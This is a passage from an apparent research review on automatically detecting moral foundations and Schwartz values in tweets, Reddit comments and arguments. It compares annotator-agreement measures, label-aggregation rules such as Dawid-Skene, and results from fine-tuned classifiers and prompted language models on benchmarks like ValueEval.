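
| Corpus | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any moral content |
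|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

These scores can be high by chance when a value is rare. Two annotators who each marked 5 per cent of comments at random would agree on 90.5 per cent of all comments, nearly always because neither had marked the comment. Their PABAK would be 0.81. The score of 0.82 for loyalty on Reddit is therefore poor evidence that the annotators saw loyalty in the same comments.

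Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, found loyalty in 13.6 per cent of the individual annotations in the Twitter corpus. If annotators marked loyalty at random at this rate, PABAK would be 0.53, so the actual 0.62 is only modestly better than chance. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and found it low to moderate on all five foundations, with authority, loyalty and purity clearly below care and fairness.

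The low scores on the news data probably have a different cause. The annotators may have disagreed mainly because they had different tasks. Each was randomly assigned one foundation to look for, and the perfect score for "any moral content" suggests that the data contain only highlighted passages. Two people who highlighted the same passage would then have been looking for the same foundation about one time in five. If a highlight for fairness counts as a "no" for care, random assignment alone produces a PABAK of about 0.36, in the middle of the reported range.

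### Three rules for the reference label

Researchers turn several annotations into one reference label in three main ways:

- **Any annotator.** A value counts as present if at least one annotator marked it. Nguyen and colleagues used this rule for Mformer.
- **Majority.** A value counts as present if at least half of the annotators marked it.
- **Bayesian estimate.** A statistical model estimates how reliable each annotator is and calculates the probability that the value is present.

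Using the majority label is the most common approach, though not everyone who does so treats that label as the truth. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's ethical judgements with those of language models, calls the majority label a "pragmatic comparison point".

The usual Bayesian method is the Dawid-Skene model, named after the two statisticians who proposed it. It assumes that each text has a true answer *z* that nobody observes directly. For a yes-or-no label, *z* is either "present" or "absent". If annotators 1 to *J* give the answers *y*₁ to *y*ⱼ, the probability of a true answer *k* is

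P(*z* = *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*y*₁ | *k*) × θ₂(*y*₂ | *k*) × … × θⱼ(*y*ⱼ | *k*)

Here π(*k*) is the share of texts whose true answer is *k*, and θ₁(*y*₁ | *k*) is the probability that annotator 1 answers *y*₁ when the true answer is *k*. The symbol ∝ means that the results for "present" and "absent" must still be rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose that 10 per cent of texts express loyalty. Three annotators each catch half of these texts and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. If only the first annotator flags a text, the calculation is:

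- present: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0125
- absent: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406
- probability of loyalty: 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406) = 0.24

The next table gives the expected results for 1,000 texts.

| Annotators who flag the text | Texts | Of these, texts that express loyalty | Probability of loyalty | Any-annotator label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | 12.5 | 0.02 | No | No |
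| 1 | 159 | 37.5 | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 44 | 37.5 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 13 | 12.5 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

Only 100 texts express loyalty, but the any-annotator rule applies the label to 216, and 128 of those 216 labels are wrong. The majority rule labels only 57 texts and misses half of the real cases. The Bayesian probabilities add up to the correct total of 100, but rounding them to yes or no at 0.50 gives the same labels as the majority rule in this example.

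The Bayesian estimate departs from the majority when annotators differ in reliability. Suppose only one person flags a text for loyalty. If that person wrongly flags 1 per cent of other texts, the probability that the text expresses loyalty rises from 0.24 to 0.61. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent, it falls from 0.24 to 0.07.

Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so a program searches for the error rates and the overall frequency of the value that best explain all the annotations. Skorski and Landowska also built in a weak initial assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. If other people rarely share an annotator's flags, the program estimates a high false positive rate for that annotator and gives their flags less weight.

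The method cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one who sees what the others miss. It also assumes that, given the true answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. Most of the Twitter annotators were liberal undergraduates at one university. If they all overlooked the same kind of appeal to loyalty, the model would mark loyalty as absent.

### Two studies of the same model

Two papers from the summer of 2025 show how much the choice of rule can matter. Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska wrote them a month apart, yet the papers reached nearly opposite conclusions.

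In July, Skórski and Landowska compared prompted models with a fine-tuned classifier, DeBERTa-v3-base, using the any-annotator rule. They concluded that language models systematically miss moral content and that fine-tuning still works better. In August, they compared three language models with individual human annotators, using a Dawid-Skene estimate instead. The models missed an average of 19.4 per cent of the cases where a value was present, and the humans missed 52.7 per cent. The models' false alarm rate was higher, at 16.1 per cent compared with 10.1 per cent for the humans.

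Both papers report tests of Claude Sonnet 4 on the Twitter corpus. The table shows the model's results for loyalty. The July figures are for the simpler of two prompts.

| | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Any annotator | Dawid-Skene estimate |
| Tweets in the dataset | 34,924 | 33,686 |
| False negative rate | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 18.7% |
| Tweets that count as loyalty (calculated) | About 30% | About 11% |
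| Tweets that Claude flagged (calculated) | About 16% | About 26% |

The last two rows are calculated from other published figures. In July, Claude's precision, recall and false positive rate together imply that about 30 per cent of the tweets counted as loyalty. For August, if 11 per cent of the tweets counted as loyalty, the annotators' average error rates would produce the 13.6 per cent of annotations that Ren and colleagues counted. The August figure is rougher because some annotators labelled far more tweets than others.

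The worked example shows roughly how much the rule can change a detector's apparent miss rate. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of the 100 texts that really express loyalty and wrongly flags 19 per cent of the rest, which is close to Claude's August result. Under the any-annotator rule, 216 texts count as loyalty, and the detector would flag about 94 of them. With the same answers from the detector, it would seem to miss 56 per cent of loyalty texts under this rule and 27 per cent under the majority rule.

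On these numbers, the label rule accounts for 36 points of the 48-point gap between Claude's two false negative rates. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the detector's false alarms are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. Both probably tend to occur on the same ambiguous tweets. If so, the detector would match more of the doubtful labels, and the rule would account for somewhat less of the gap.

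The rule cannot explain all of it, because Claude's answers also changed. How often a model flags loyalty doesn't depend on what the annotators said. Claude flagged about 16 per cent of tweets in July. Its false positive rate of 18.7 per cent in August means it must have flagged at least that share of tweets then, however rare loyalty was.

The slightly smaller dataset in August does not explain the difference. Removing the 1,238 missing tweets from the July data would have raised Claude's share only from about 15.6 to 16.1 per cent, even if Claude had flagged none of them.

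The prompt is a more likely explanation. The August prompt described the model as an expert in moral psychology and had it mark each foundation true or false. The July paper describes a simple prompt and an engineered one but prints neither. With the engineered prompt, Claude flagged about 23 per cent of the tweets, and its false negative rate for loyalty fell from 67.6 to 61.2 per cent. That rate is still three times the August figure, even though the share of flagged tweets was close to the August level. This also suggests that most of the gap comes from the label rule.

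The any-annotator rule would make human annotators appear to under-detect moral content much as the models do. If 30 per cent of tweets count as loyalty because at least one annotator marked them, and a typical annotation marks loyalty 13.6 per cent of the time, then the average annotator misses about 55 per cent of the loyalty tweets. The July paper did not include human annotators in its comparison, so its results don't show this. It treats the models' need for explicit encouragement to report more values as a sign that they inherently under-detect moral content.

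The fine-tuned classifier did much better than Claude under the same rule. It missed 27 per cent of the loyalty tweets and had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for Claude. The classifier had learned from thousands of these labels what at least one annotator was likely to mark. That is an advantage for anyone who wants to reproduce such labels, but it does not show that the classifier understands loyalty better. The August paper did not test a fine-tuned classifier, so it leaves open how fine-tuned and prompted models compare.

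### Do models beat human annotators?

Skorski and Landowska conclude from the August results that language models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy. In detecting loyalty in Twitter posts, Claude scored 81 per cent and the average annotator scored 72.

Precision and F1 give a different result because loyalty is rare. If 11 per cent of the tweets express loyalty, about 35 per cent of Claude's loyalty reports would be right, compared with 44 per cent of an average annotator's. The F1 scores would be almost the same, 0.49 for Claude and 0.48 for the annotator. Claude finds more of the loyalty tweets but also produces many more false alarms.

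Including the news data also makes the gap between the models' and humans' false positive rates look smaller than it is on social media. On Twitter and Reddit alone, the models missed about 17 per cent of cases on average and the humans missed about 50 per cent. The false positive rates were about 18 per cent for the models and 7 per cent for the humans.

False alarms matter even more for the simpler question of whether a text has any moral content, because a model that flags each absent foundation fairly often will find at least one in many non-moral texts. On this question, the three models ranked between the 14th and 57th percentiles of the annotators for Twitter and Reddit texts. In the July study, Claude with the engineered prompt found moral content in 63 per cent of the Reddit comments for which no annotator had marked a foundation.

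The percentile ranks are also less precise than they sound, because only six people annotated the Reddit comments. GPT-5 mini, which Skorski and Landowska tested only on news, did less well, placing close to the middle of the human ranking for authority, loyalty and sanctity.

A more basic problem is that the models helped determine the reference labels. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the Dawid-Skene estimate as one more annotator. In the worked example, a text with one human flag has a 0.24 probability of expressing loyalty. That probability rises to 0.57 if a model with Claude's August error rates also flags the text, and drops to 0.07 if it doesn't. The model's own annotation therefore determines which side of 0.50 the text falls on.

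A method that estimates human annotators' error rates could reasonably treat a language model as another annotator if annotators made their errors independently and each text had enough human annotations. The data do not fully meet these conditions. Ren and colleagues found that the Twitter annotators worked in separate groups, some of which had no tweets in common. They argue that this prevents researchers from estimating annotators' ability and tweets' difficulty across the whole corpus. Adding a language model that labels every tweet connects the groups, but comparisons between them then depend partly on the model's answers.

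The problem is worst for the news data, which have only about 1.3 human annotations per segment. Many segments must have just one, so the model supplies the only other label. A person's estimated reliability then depends heavily on how often they agree with the model. If highlights for one foundation counted as negative answers for the others, the estimate would also penalize people for missing values they were never asked to look for. The models' high rankings on these data, such as the 98th percentile that two of them reached for care, are therefore weak evidence that they detect moral values in news better than people do.

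An independent expert also reviewed posts in which a model had found substantially more moral content than the annotators had, and agreed with the model in most cases. This shows that annotators overlook moral content, but it is weak evidence about overall error rates because the posts were chosen for one kind of disagreement. A fairer test would use a random sample, include posts where only the humans had reported a value, and hide the source of each label from the expert.

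The published examples show why the distinction matters. In one Reddit comment, the writer calls it "immoral and extremely disrespectful" that a therapist shared confidential information with a friend. The comment clearly has moral content, and Skorski and Landowska present it as a case that every annotator missed. But the annotators may have marked it as thin morality, which the July study counted as no foundation. Claude reported all five foundations, and justified sanctity by saying that the writer treated confidentiality as sacred. It was right that the comment is moral, but several of its five labels are doubtful.

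An earlier study, *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025), kept the model from influencing the reference label. It left out one annotator at a time, took the majority vote of the others as the reference, and scored both the missing annotator and the language model against it. On Reddit comments about everyday life, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the annotators. This average gives more weight to annotators with more relevant cases. With equal weights, the gap narrowed, with GPT-4 at 0.60 and the annotators at 0.57. The best annotator for each foundation did slightly better than GPT-4, at 0.71 against 0.69.

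The comments in this test were easier than usual. Bulla and colleagues left out the French politics forums because agreement there was low. They also dropped comments that had only one annotator, that annotators were unsure about, or that some annotators called non-moral while others assigned a foundation. This left 5,594 of the 10,717 comments on everyday life and US politics. In the worked example, a similar filter would remove every text with one or two flags, which is 203 of the 216 texts that anyone flagged. The result therefore provides little evidence about the ambiguous comments on which the July and August papers differ most.

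Bulla and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is closer to the average human judgement than a typical person is. This plausible explanation makes the result less surprising. A majority vote smooths out individual lapses and unusual readings, so a detector that has learned the most common reading can outscore most of the people who voted, even if it detects nothing in a text that people miss.

### What disagreement says about readers

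All three rules turn different readings into a single answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead try to predict how different people will read a text. This approach, called perspectivism, treats disagreement as information, although some disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear texts.

Falk and Lapesa looked for causes of disagreement in the texts themselves. Features such as complexity, emotion and irony explained about 18 per cent of the variation in disagreement on Twitter, 10 per cent on Reddit and 3 per cent in a collection of arguments labelled with human values. Annotators tended to disagree more about complex and ironic posts and less about posts that told a story. Differences between readers could explain some of the remaining variation, but these results don't prove that they do.

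They also trained a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each value, known as a soft label. If one of three annotators marks loyalty, the training target is 0.33. This estimates the share of readers who see loyalty in the text, whereas the Bayesian probability of 0.24 in the worked example estimates how likely it is that loyalty is really there. The classifier trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of human answers better than one trained on majority votes.

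Ren and colleagues went further and predicted the answers of each of the 23 Twitter annotators. They started with a fine-tuned BERT classifier that gives a tweet three scores for each foundation: one each for its virtue side, its vice side and its absence. The simpler of two versions added three numbers for each annotator, which raise or lower these scores according to that person's habits. The other gave each annotator a separate set of weights for interpreting the tweet. Average F1 for individual annotations rose from 62.6 without information about the annotator to 66.8 with the simpler version and 72.8 with the other.

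The improvement was greatest for authority, purity and loyalty, where the annotators agreed least. If their disagreements had been random, knowing who the annotator was would not have helped. But predictable disagreements need not be moral ones, since some people may need less evidence before they mark a value. The simpler version performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with each annotator's overall frequency of using each label. This suggests that much of that version's gain came from how readily people used a label.

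Habits also varied by foundation. Two annotators leaned towards harm rather than care, but one marked fairness as a virtue unusually often and the other unusually rarely. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or values, so they could not test whether either explained these patterns. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) describes a newer corpus that records such details, including annotators' religion, political ideology and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire.

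Disagreement seems to be greater still when people without special training look for Schwartz values. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 people in the United States. One post stated that not every disability is visible. Its annotators all agreed that it expressed concern for other people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging others, which is hard to dismiss as a mistake.

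Agreement between people was low across the dataset, and a standard GPT model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other. This contrasts with the result from Bulla and colleagues, but they made a different comparison. A model that predicts the most common reading can do well against a majority vote of trained annotators and still predict poorly how any particular person will read a text.

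Epstein and colleagues then fine-tuned a model and used a small number of each person's own ratings to adjust its predictions for that person. These predictions correlated with the person's ratings 66 per cent more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28 per cent more strongly than the consensus did. These are relative gains from a low starting point, so the personalised predictions could still be wrong fairly often.

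Researchers have also tried to predict which values a person will see in a text without using any of that person's earlier value labels. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues asked five computer science students to label the sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and values in 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy. The students agreed moderately on topics, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, but their kappa for values was 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

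Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a comment and asked which values a particular student would find in it. Without information about the student, the model's average F1 was 0.22. When the prompt included the student's other labels for that comment and nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.35. Adding only one type of label did not improve results overall. The best result, 0.44, was for the student who knew most about value theory, perhaps because that student used the labels more consistently. With five students and 50 comments, the study can only suggest that how people read values in a text is connected to how they read other aspects of it. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) instead proposes representing readers with short written descriptions of the values that would explain their ratings.

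The instructions may also partly explain why agreement was close to zero. The students were told to reflect their own perspectives, and most had little experience with the 54 detailed values they had to choose from. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which covers the use of moral values to support a demand, the most experienced group of annotators had the highest agreement. Training can therefore remove some disagreement, either by correcting misunderstandings or by teaching everyone the same convention.

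A study that needs one answer per text still needs a rule for deciding the label, even if it predicts how each annotator would read the text. Ren and colleagues tried to produce a single answer by predicting how all 23 annotators would label each tweet and averaging the predictions. Their best model for individual annotators did substantially worse against the combined labels than an ordinary classifier. It had to predict how people would read tweets on topics they had never annotated, and those predictions added noise to the average.

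## Finding the value behind an argument and telling it from similar values

When annotators disagree about a post, they can usually point to the words or events that prompted their answers. Arguments are harder because the value often appears in neither. Suppose someone says that the state should introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to every resident, because people could then count on paying next month's rent. The stated reason is only a prediction. It supports the policy once the reader adds a premise about what is good:

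- Stated premise: With a basic income, people could count on paying next month's rent.
- Unstated premise: It is good for people's lives to be secure.
- Conclusion: The state should introduce a basic income.

A detector has to find the argument's unstated premise. A speaker who says that a basic income would make lives more secure uses the word "secure" but doesn't state that security is good. Someone who believes that too much security makes people idle could agree that a basic income would have this effect and still oppose it.

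Several premises could fill the gap, because the speaker may care about security, equality, helping people in need, or the freedom to leave a bad job. Knowing which side the speaker is on isn't enough to tell which value is behind the argument. *Exploring Morality in Argumentation* (Kobbe, Rehbein and colleagues, 2020) gives two arguments against legalising prostitution. One is that it is a form of violence against women, which is a matter of care. The other is that it is a source of sexually transmitted disease, which fits purity better.

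The idea that an argument's force depends on its audience's values goes back to the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who argued in the 1950s that audiences differ less in which values they accept than in how they rank them. In 2003 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon built this idea into a formal model, in which each argument promotes a value and some arguments attack others. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Suppose the argument about rent promotes security. *Are 'red wall' constituencies really opposed to progressive policy?* (Johnson, Johnson and Nettle, 2022) describes policymakers' fear that socially conservative voters will see a basic income as giving others "something for nothing". That objection promotes proportionality, the principle that rewards should match merit. As an attack on the rent argument,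 it fails with an audience that ranks security above proportionality and succeeds with one that ranks proportionality higher, even if the two audiences agree on every fact. The objection that a basic income would push up rents and leave tenants less secure also promotes security, so it succeeds however an audience ranks the values.

A detector could supply the value of each argument, but the model also needs the audience's ranking. Some arguments contain their own ranking. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who admits that social media may make people less polite but calls it good because it fosters free speech. This speaker ranks free speech above politeness, and a detector that returned the two values as an unordered list would lose that ranking.

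### From five foundations to 54 values

Kobbe and colleagues made an early attempt to label arguments with the moral foundations. Two of them annotated 320 arguments on 16 topics from online debate sites, and the team then tested several detectors on the annotated arguments. The table shows how often the annotators agreed and how well three methods did. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

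| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that both annotators marked | 60 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Arguments that only one marked | 73 | 37 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| F1, random guessing | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| F1, word list | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| F1, fine-tuned BERT | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

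At least one annotator saw purity in 63 arguments, but both saw it in only 13. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list, did worse on average than random guessing, though it had beaten guessing on all five foundations in tweets. BERT was clearly better for care and fairness, but hardly better than guessing for authority. Because Kobbe and colleagues had trained these detectors on tweets, some of the weakness on arguments must come from the change in text type. The results still fit the idea that arguments rely on values without using the words associated with them.

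The word list did have a high F1, 0.85, for detecting whether an argument had any moral content. But at least one annotator found a moral foundation in 252 of the 320 arguments. If one annotator was enough for an argument to count as moral, a detector that labeled every argument moral would score 0.88.

*Quantitative and qualitative analysis of moral foundations in argumentation* reports a more favourable figure for word lists, an estimated accuracy of 83 per cent for automatic labels on about 9,000 arguments. But accuracy can be high simply because a value is rare. On the arguments from Kobbe and colleagues, a detector that never reported loyalty would still be at least 92 per cent accurate for that value.

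Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) suspected that moral foundations were too vague for arguments, so they turned to Schwartz's more specific values. Their paper, *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, lists 54 values, such as "have privacy", "be polite" and "have a comfortable life", and groups them into 20 categories. Nineteen of the categories come from Schwartz's refined circle of values, and the team added one for objectivity.

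Their annotation method made the unstated premise explicit. Annotators read an argument and imagined asking the speaker "Why is that good?" For each of the 54 values, they then decided whether the speaker might answer "Because it is good to..." followed by that value. For the argument about rent, "because it is good to have a comfortable life" is a plausible answer, but "because it is good to be polite" isn't.

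The word "might" makes this a generous test, because a value counts if it could plausibly justify the argument, even if the author didn't have it in mind. One argument in the collection supports austerity because it would reduce the country's deficit. Its labels are having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible. All three are reasonable, but the text does not show which of them motivated the author.

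Three crowdworkers annotated each of 5,270 arguments for all 54 values, making about 850,000 judgements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.49. Kobbe and colleagues reported an average of 0.40 on the same measure with only five categories. The two studies used different texts and annotators, but the comparison gives no sign that a longer list of more specific values lowers agreement.

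The first detectors did poorly. A fine-tuned BERT model had a macro-F1 of 0.25 on the 54 values and 0.34 on the 20 categories, compared with 0.16 and 0.28 for a program that reported every value for every argument. BERT's F1 was much higher on "have good health", at 0.81. Kiesel and colleagues had put all arguments for and against the same conclusion in the same part of the data, so the detectors could not succeed by memorising the usual values for a debate.

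### The 2023 competition

The team then enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments and used it for ValueEval 2023, a public competition to detect the 20 categories. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes the data. Most arguments came from an American collection on 71 controversial topics. Others came from a citizens' forum on the future of Europe, an Indian website for debate preparation, a Chinese question-and-answer site, an Islamic religious text and *The New York Times*.

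Three annotators again labelled each argument. Agreement on the new arguments was somewhat lower, at 0.41, and an expert reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers had disagreed. All the annotators had Western backgrounds, so the labels for the Chinese and Islamic texts reflect how Western readers interpreted the values in them.

Thirty-nine teams took part. The best macro-F1 on the main test set was 0.56, compared with 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for reporting every value. The winning team, which entered under the name Adam Smith, combined 12 fine-tuned classifiers:

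1. They started from two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and gave RoBERTa extra training on the whole American collection of arguments, without value labels.
2. They fine-tuned each model in two ways, either to minimise its prediction error or to maximise F1.
3. They repeated each of these four combinations on three different splits of the training data, which produced 12 classifiers.
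4. For each argument and value, they averaged the 12 probabilities.
5. They reported the value if the average passed a threshold, which was the same for all 20 categories and which they had chosen on separate data.

Averaging helps because classifiers with different training tend to make different mistakes. But the team may have combined more classifiers than necessary. In its own tests, three of the DeBERTa classifiers did slightly better than all 12, and a rival team reached 0.55 with one larger DeBERTa model. The RoBERTa models also had an unusual advantage on the main test set. Most of the test arguments came from the American collection, so the models' extra training had probably included the text of those arguments, though not the answers.

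Scores varied far more between values than between the leading teams. The highest F1 any team reached was 0.87 for nature, but only 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face (protecting one's public image) and humility. The winning system scored 0.22 for stimulation and 0.29 for hedonism.

Rarity explains part of this. Pleasure, the only value in the hedonism category, appears in 3.3 per cent of the arguments, so a classifier has few examples to learn from, and F1 tends to be lower for rare values anyway. But nature isn't common either, since its three values together cover at most 12 per cent of the arguments, whereas "be just" alone appears in 24 per cent.

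Vocabulary probably also affects how easy a value is to detect, as Kiesel and colleagues suggested in 2022. Arguments that rely on the value of nature nearly always mention the environment, animals or pollution, while arguments that rely on humility could be about almost anything. A high F1 for nature may therefore show only that the value can be guessed from the topic.

BERT and many of the competing systems did worse on the objectivity category than a program that always answered yes. Schwartz and colleagues had left truth-seeking out of their refined list because it correlated with values on every side of the circle. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have struggled for the same reason. If being logical can serve almost any motive, it is hard to place among the other values.

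The top five systems together found 74 per cent of the values in the reference labels, but all five agreed on only 44 per cent. Combining their answers by vote did not improve the best score on the main test set, because any gain in precision came with a similar loss in recall. The winner's F1 was lower on the two less familiar sources, at 0.40 for the Islamic text and 0.27 for the newspaper.

### Adding large language models

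Asking a language model to find the values behind an argument worked poorly at first. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, whether an argument relied on each value. Without training examples, the model had an F1 of 0.19, lower than the score of a program that always answers yes. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.53, close to the competition winner's score.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EAVIT*, combined a fine-tuned model with a prompted one. Their method has a cheap model settle the clear cases and leaves the doubtful ones to a stronger model:

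1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13b-chat on the competition's training data. GPT-4o-mini had added a short explanation to each label and written about 8,000 further examples, many of them for rare values.
2. The fine-tuned model labels each argument five times, with some randomness in its answers.
3. A program accepts the values that appear in all five answers and rejects those that appear in none.
4. The values that appear in one to four answers become candidates. There are 3.3 of these per argument on average, out of 20.
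5. GPT-4o receives the argument with definitions of the candidates only, and decides which of them are relevant.

For the argument about rent, personal security might appear in all five answers and politeness in none. If equality appeared in two, GPT-4o's output would determine whether it was included.

The table compares the methods on the 2023 test set. Zhu and colleagues ran all the tests of GPT-4o.

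| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, zero-shot | 0.19 |
| Report every value | 0.26 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, all 20 values in one prompt | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.53 |
| Competition winner, 12 classifiers | 0.56 |
| EAVIT's fine-tuned model alone | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, one value at a time with reasoning | 0.58 |
| EAVIT with GPT-4o | 0.69 |

The combination beat both parts by more than ten points. Zhu and colleagues say this is because the small model understands text less well and the large one does worse when its prompt contains a long list of definitions. Another likely reason is that the fine-tuned model has learned the annotators' habits and passes some of this information to GPT-4o through its list of candidates. The comparison with the competition winner is slightly uneven, because the organisers withheld the test labels from the 2023 teams but had published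 them by the time of the later study.

When GPT-4o considered one value at a time, reasoning before answering raised its F1 from 0.54 to 0.58, and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 0.50 to 0.57. But Chen and colleagues found that asking for reasons made the results worse for the moral foundations. The difference may arise because a tweet often displays its moral content, whereas the reader of an argument has to work out why the stated reason would support the conclusion. The prompts and models also differed, which could also explain the results.

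### From arguments to single sentences

The next competition, Touché 2024, replaced short arguments with single sentences from longer texts in several languages, and the organisers supplied machine translations into English. Annotators marked which of Schwartz's 19 refined values each sentence expressed, and whether the sentence presented the value as attained or constrained. For example, a sentence about a court upholding press freedom and one about a government closing a newspaper could both express freedom of thought, but the first would present it as attained and the second as constrained.

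According to *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), the English version has 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents. About half of the sentences express no value, and the rest express an average of 1.13 values. In the main part of the 2023 data, by contrast, around nine in ten arguments had at least two value categories. Each individual value is also rare in the newer data, ranging from 8.6 per cent of sentences for the security of society to 0.24 per cent for humility.

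A fine-tuned DeBERTa model had a macro-F1 of 0.29 on these sentences, about half the winning score from 2023. This doesn't mean that detectors got worse. Rare labels lower the score, and a single sentence may depend on a conclusion that the author stated two paragraphs earlier. Someone who reads only "Many tenants could not pay their rent last winter" cannot know whether it supports a basic income, rent control or neither.

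### Putting the circle into the detector

Most detectors treat the values as unrelated labels, even though Schwartz's theory arranges them in a circle. In two 2026 studies, Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso used the English sentences from Touché 2024 to test whether this structure could make up for the lack of evidence in single sentences.

*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses the broad regions of the circle as a gate. A first classifier decides whether a sentence belongs to a region such as conservation. A second classifier can report tradition only if the first has placed the sentence in conservation. The gate can prevent some false alarms, but it cannot add correct detections. Suppose 100 sentences express tradition and the second classifier would find 50 of them by itself. If the gate lets through 40 of those 50, recall falls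 from 0.50 to 0.40.

For three of four broad groupings of values, the best detector without the gate did significantly better than the best one with it. The fourth showed no significant difference. A preliminary gate that removed sentences with no values didn't improve the F1 for telling two opposite halves of the circle apart, which stayed at 0.58 on the full test set. The F1 rose to 0.77 only when Yeste and Rosso scored just the sentences that had passed this gate.

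Yeste and Rosso conclude that adjusting the threshold for each value and combining several classifiers are more worthwhile. Their largest example of a threshold gain is a rise from 0.41 to 0.57 in separating values with a social focus from those with a personal focus, but tuning thresholds alone raised their basic classifier only to 0.43. The versions that reached 0.57 also had extra information, such as word-list scores. Combining classifiers brought smaller improvements, for instance from 0.286 to 0.303 on one group of values.

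For *Beyond Independent Labels* they replaced the gate with a mild preference. The 19 values sit at equal intervals around a circle. Two values count as neighbours if they are at most two steps apart, and as opposites if they are at least eight steps apart. A trained classifier first gives each value a probability *p*, and each value has its own threshold *t*. The evidence for a value is

evidence = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

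which is positive when *p* is above the threshold. The program then compares possible sets of values for the sentence and picks the one with the highest total:

score = sum of the evidence for the chosen values + bonus for neighbouring pairs − 0.2 for each opposite pair

The bonus is at most 0.1 per pair. Suppose a sentence strongly expresses dominance, a form of power, and the classifier also gives dependability, a form of benevolence, a probability of 0.33. The threshold is 0.30, so dependability would pass on its own, with evidence of 0.14. But it lies opposite dominance, which carries a penalty of 0.20. Including it would change the score by 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06, so the program leaves it out. At a probability of 0.40, the evidence would be 0.44, enough to keep both values. Being able to keep both matters because real texts sometimes appeal to opposing values.

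The method changed the answers for only 2.5 per cent of the test sentences, and macro-F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, well within chance variation. A measure of how well the predicted values fitted the circle did improve, falling from 0.563 to 0.548 (lower is better). The measure hardly changed when Yeste and Rosso scrambled the order of the values, and they conclude that the true order matters.

This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because the measure penalises mistakes according to their position on Schwartz's circle. That gives a method that uses the same circle a built-in advantage over one that uses a scrambled version. A gain in F1 would have been independent evidence, but F1 did not improve. Building the circle into the classifier's training was no more successful. One version gave an F1 of 0.296 with the true order and 0.295 with a random one, and another reduced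 F1 to 0.165.

They also described the circle in a prompt to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. This raised the number of values it assigned per sentence from 1.07 to 1.50, and its F1 dropped slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240. Qwen had no training examples, while the DeBERTa classifier had about 45,000. Newer models could respond differently.

The circle may have helped so little because it describes which values people tend to hold together, not which values a sentence expresses. Knowing that people who value tradition also tend to value conformity doesn't help in deciding which of the two a sentence about obeying one's grandparents expresses.

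### Confusing one value with its neighbour

Chetvergov and colleagues studied such close decisions directly in July 2026. They gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values, and asked them to rank the three values that best fit each text. The prompt named the values but didn't define them. Twenty models gave enough usable answers for the analysis.

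The models put the right value first in 68 per cent of cases and among their top three in 89 per cent. Gemma-4-26B, a mid-sized open model, did best, putting the right value first in 86 per cent of cases.

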